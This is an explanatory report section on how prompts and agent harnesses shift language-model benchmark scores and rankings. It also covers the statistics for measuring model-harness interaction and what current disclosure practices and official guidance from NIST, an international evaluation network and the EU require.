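Tuning a harness can raise scores substantially. Zhang and colleagues list a case in which an automated method revised the harness around GPT-5.4 and raised the model's Terminal-Bench 2 score from 69.7% to 77.0%. In another, changes to the prompt, the checks and the software between model and tools raised a score from 52.8% to 66.5% with the model unchanged. A better harness may help every model, so these gains don't show that the new harness suited one model specifically.

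*Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested tuned prompts on seven benchmarks of general and medical knowledge. The baseline was the fixed prompt from Stanford's HELM, which did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Of the four alternatives, one was a plain prompt in a new layout, and another added a request to reason first. The other two also used software to choose solved examples for each model, and in one of them the software rewrote the instructions as well.

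| Average over seven benchmarks (%) | HELM prompt | Request to reason, same for all | Model's best prompt | Gain from best prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 2.3 |

Almost all of the improvement came from asking every model to reason. Choosing the best prompt for each model added only 0.3 points on average, so the experiment is better evidence for changing the shared prompt than for tuning prompts individually. The gain was smallest for o3 Mini, probably because it is a reasoning model and already worked through problems without being told to. HELM's prompt would then have lowered its score less than those of the other three models.

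The order of two models changed on three of the seven benchmarks, but the three cases are not equally convincing:

- On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations based on patient notes, o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% with the HELM prompt. With each model's best prompt, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. The new lead is a tie for practical purposes, but the loss of a 13-point gap on 1,000 questions is too large to be chance.
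- On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead.
- On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini's 0.8-point lead over Claude became a 2.2-point deficit. Both differences are within the margin of error.

Aali and colleagues later added two models and retitled the paper *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, the version described in the first section. In one test on MedCalc-Bench, they kept the instructions and examples fixed and varied only whether the prompt asked for reasoning. Asking for reasoning raised the average score of the small model Qwen3 4B from 8.7% to 21.7% and that of GPT-4o from 19.9% to 26.8%, which cut GPT-4o's lead from 11.2 points to 5.1.

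Anyone who tries many prompts and reports the best score will benefit from luck. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good and that each score has an independent standard error of three points, as on a single pass through GPQA-Diamond. The best of the 20 scores will then be about 5.6 points too high on average, and an equally capable model tested with only one prompt will appear worse by that amount. In practice the effect would be smaller, because every prompt is tested on the same questions and the errors are therefore partly shared.

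Aali and colleagues tuned on separate material, as METR does when it chooses a harness, so their software never used the test questions. The "best prompt" column in the table doesn't quite follow this rule, because they picked the highest of five test scores for each model. With so few candidates and such similar scores, the effect is probably small.

Tuning a prompt on separate questions keeps it from fitting the test, but doesn't ensure that every model gets the same amount of help. In Aali and colleagues' study, Qwen3 4B with a tuned prompt scored slightly above the 78.4% listed for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on HELM's public leaderboard. This shows how much a good prompt can help a small model, but DeepSeek-R1 might have improved with a tuned prompt too, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen3 4B is better.

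Equal effort is also hard to define. Testers could spend the same amount on each model, or keep tuning each one until its score stops rising. A fixed budget favours models whose good prompts are easy to find, and staff who know a model well will get more from the same budget. The most expensive search in Aali and colleagues' study cost less than $10, but tuning a whole agent harness would cost far more.

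Aali and colleagues warn that prompt tuning could encourage developers to game leaderboards unless reports include the budget for the prompt search. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record every revision of a tuned setup, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Readers of that record could at least see if one model's setup had been revised 20 times and another's twice.

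### Testing every model in several harnesses

Zhang and colleagues propose directly measuring how models and harnesses interact. The smallest design has two models, two harnesses and one set of tasks. The tester runs all four combinations with the same task order, computing environment, scoring program, model settings and stopping rules. The two harnesses must differ in a way that could plausibly matter, for example in how they shorten the history or report errors.

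Aali and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro can serve as an example, with two prompts in place of two complete harnesses.

| MMLU-Pro score (%) | HELM prompt | Request to reason | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 75.3 | +9.2 |
| o3 Mini | 77.1 | 76.2 | −0.9 |
| o3 Mini's lead | 11.0 | 0.9 | |

The interaction is 11.0 − 0.9 = 10.1 points. Treating the four published margins of error as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 points, so the choice of prompt very probably favours one of the models. This is the largest interaction among the six possible pairs of models.

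Depending on the prompt, o3 Mini leads by between one and 11 points. The order of the two models did not change, so reporting this range is more useful than counting only reversals, which would miss the effect.

For larger grids, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of reversals, the variance due to models and to harnesses, and a statistic called partial eta squared:

η² = SS(interaction) / [SS(interaction) + SS(error)]

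SS is a sum of squared deviations. The statistic shows how large the interaction is compared with the random variation between repeated runs, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The formula gives about 0.92 for the individual runs of Zhang and colleagues' own 3 × 3 experiment. This value isn't decisive, because the error term covers only repeated runs and leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the statistic tends to be too high in small grids.

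The price of a grid depends mostly on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' nine combinations cost $215.79 in total, or about $24 each, so a 2 × 2 grid on the same tasks would cost around $96. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, so a 2 × 2 grid there would cost about $69,000 even at the lowest price. A tester with less money could run the full grid on a sample of tasks, but the margin of error would be wider.

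Choosing the harnesses is harder than paying for them, because the measured variance depends on how much they differ. Zhang and colleagues note that there is still no agreed way to measure how much two harnesses differ. A tester could also try many harnesses and publish only the results from those in which a favoured model wins. OpenAI's advice to choose the set in advance would prevent this if the tester published the choice before the first run.

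A sensible way to compare two commercial models would be to run both in each developer's own harness and in a neutral one. If one model scores higher even in the other developer's harness, its lead is unlikely to come from a favourable setup. If each model scores higher only in its own developer's harness, the tester should report that and not name an overall winner.

### Publishing the setup

Zhang and colleagues also want every agent score to come with a harness card, a seven-layer description of the harness. The table shows part of the card for the most complete harness in their experiment.

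| Layer | What the card covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, time and step limits | 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Tool list, descriptions and error messages | Only tools relevant to the task, structured error messages |
| Context | Length limit, summaries and memory | 32,000 tokens, old steps summarised |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries and stopping rules | Three attempts after a failed tool call |
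| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, last ten states kept |
| Verification | Answer reading and checks | Self-checks and checks of all output |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of permitted tools |

Such a card would give leaderboard readers much of the information they now have to guess. However, none of its fields explicitly covers which company hosted the model or whether the model's private reasoning stayed available between steps, and both can change a score.

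*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers some of this with a shared file format for results of all kinds. A record identifies the model, the benchmark, who ran the test, the service or program that ran the model, and the settings, and it explains how to interpret the score. It can also include the prompt and answer for each question. Programs convert the output of three widely used harnesses into this format. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

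The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. The collection also keeps contradictory scores. It includes both 63.7% and 48.8% for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, the two figures behind the 2023 leaderboard dispute, with details showing that different harnesses produced them.

### How much evaluators disclose

Records leave out much of the information the format has room for. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, giving equal weight to the 31 reporting formats in the collection. The model's name was always present, but the temperature appeared in only 23% of records and the hosting service in 27%. When each result was counted equally, the hosting service was missing or marked unknown for 98% of results.

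*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-answering or programming tests. An auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of up to five categories, based on the paper and its public code.

| Average score for disclosure | Agent benchmarks | Older static tests |
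|---|---|---|
| Version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers got full marks for the harness, though seven described theirs at least in part. The standard was strict, requiring a digital fingerprint of the exact computing environment. The agent papers did worse mainly in other categories, since their average without the harness category would be 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, however, suggest that this category, which applies only to agents, lowered the agents' overall score.

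The zero for cost is less reliable. MBPP, one of the older tests, received full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench reported similar information and received zero. Excluding cost raises the averages to 0.47 for agents and 0.71 for static tests, so the gap remains. One auditor and 12 papers are too few to establish its exact size. The audited papers introduced benchmarks, and later reports of model scores may disclose more or less.

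Evaluation software makes good reporting harder because it often lacks the necessary features. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses and found that 96.5% could calculate averages and similar summaries, but only 22.8% could estimate the uncertainty of a score. Only 21.1% offered a ready-made container, a package that reproduces the computing environment. Where a harness lacks either feature, users who want it have to add it themselves. The sample was limited to fairly popular public projects, so private harnesses may differ.

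Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and conclude that harnesses should record their settings automatically. They supply small additions that make two existing agent harnesses write such a record after each run. This seems more promising than asking authors to reconstruct the details months later.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it is voluntary and covers language models and agents. Its three parts deal with choosing benchmarks for a stated purpose, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, presents a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty of scores and applies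 it to 22 models on three benchmarks. Such estimates help readers judge whether a difference in scores is due to chance, but a precise score can still come from a harness that favours one model.

The international network's guidance from July 2026 builds on the NIST draft and gives more detail about elicitation. It warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, and that fitting the setup too closely to the test can misrepresent the model in other ways. It also asks evaluators to approximate real use as closely as is practical. However, it covers automated tests in general and leaves agent harness design to other documents, including the NIST draft.

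The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. According to the network's summary, an appendix on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test set out to measure rather than a flaw in its design, and external validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. An unsuitable harness can undermine both kinds of validity while leaving the result reproducible, because anyone who repeats the test with the same harness will get the same misleading score.

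### What disclosure leaves open

A complete description shows what was chosen, but not which model the choice favoured. If ARC Prize had published a harness card in July 2026, readers might have suspected a problem with its memory rules. They would still have needed new runs to calculate how many points GPT-5.6 Sol was losing and whether Claude was losing as many.

A description may also list settings that never took effect, as when Microsoft Azure ignored the request for high reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 user-reported problems with evaluation harnesses. About 7% involved settings that were missing, unsuitable or not passed on correctly, and another 8% involved code that ran normally but produced wrong results. A card filled in from the intended settings would reveal neither kind of error.

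Records of individual answers can expose some of these faults. When Batzner and colleagues repeated official HELM tests, they found that the model Pythia's published answers on a reasoning benchmark were empty and had scored zero. Their own run produced real answers with low scores. On another benchmark, the same recipe selected different test examples because the order of the data had changed. Finding the cause of a discrepancy sometimes required information that nobody had saved.

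Shared records are more informative when they include several models run in the same harnesses. Batzner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 this way on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Switching from the benchmark's own agent to Claude Code lowered the cost for both models, but substantially raised one model's accuracy and reduced the other's.
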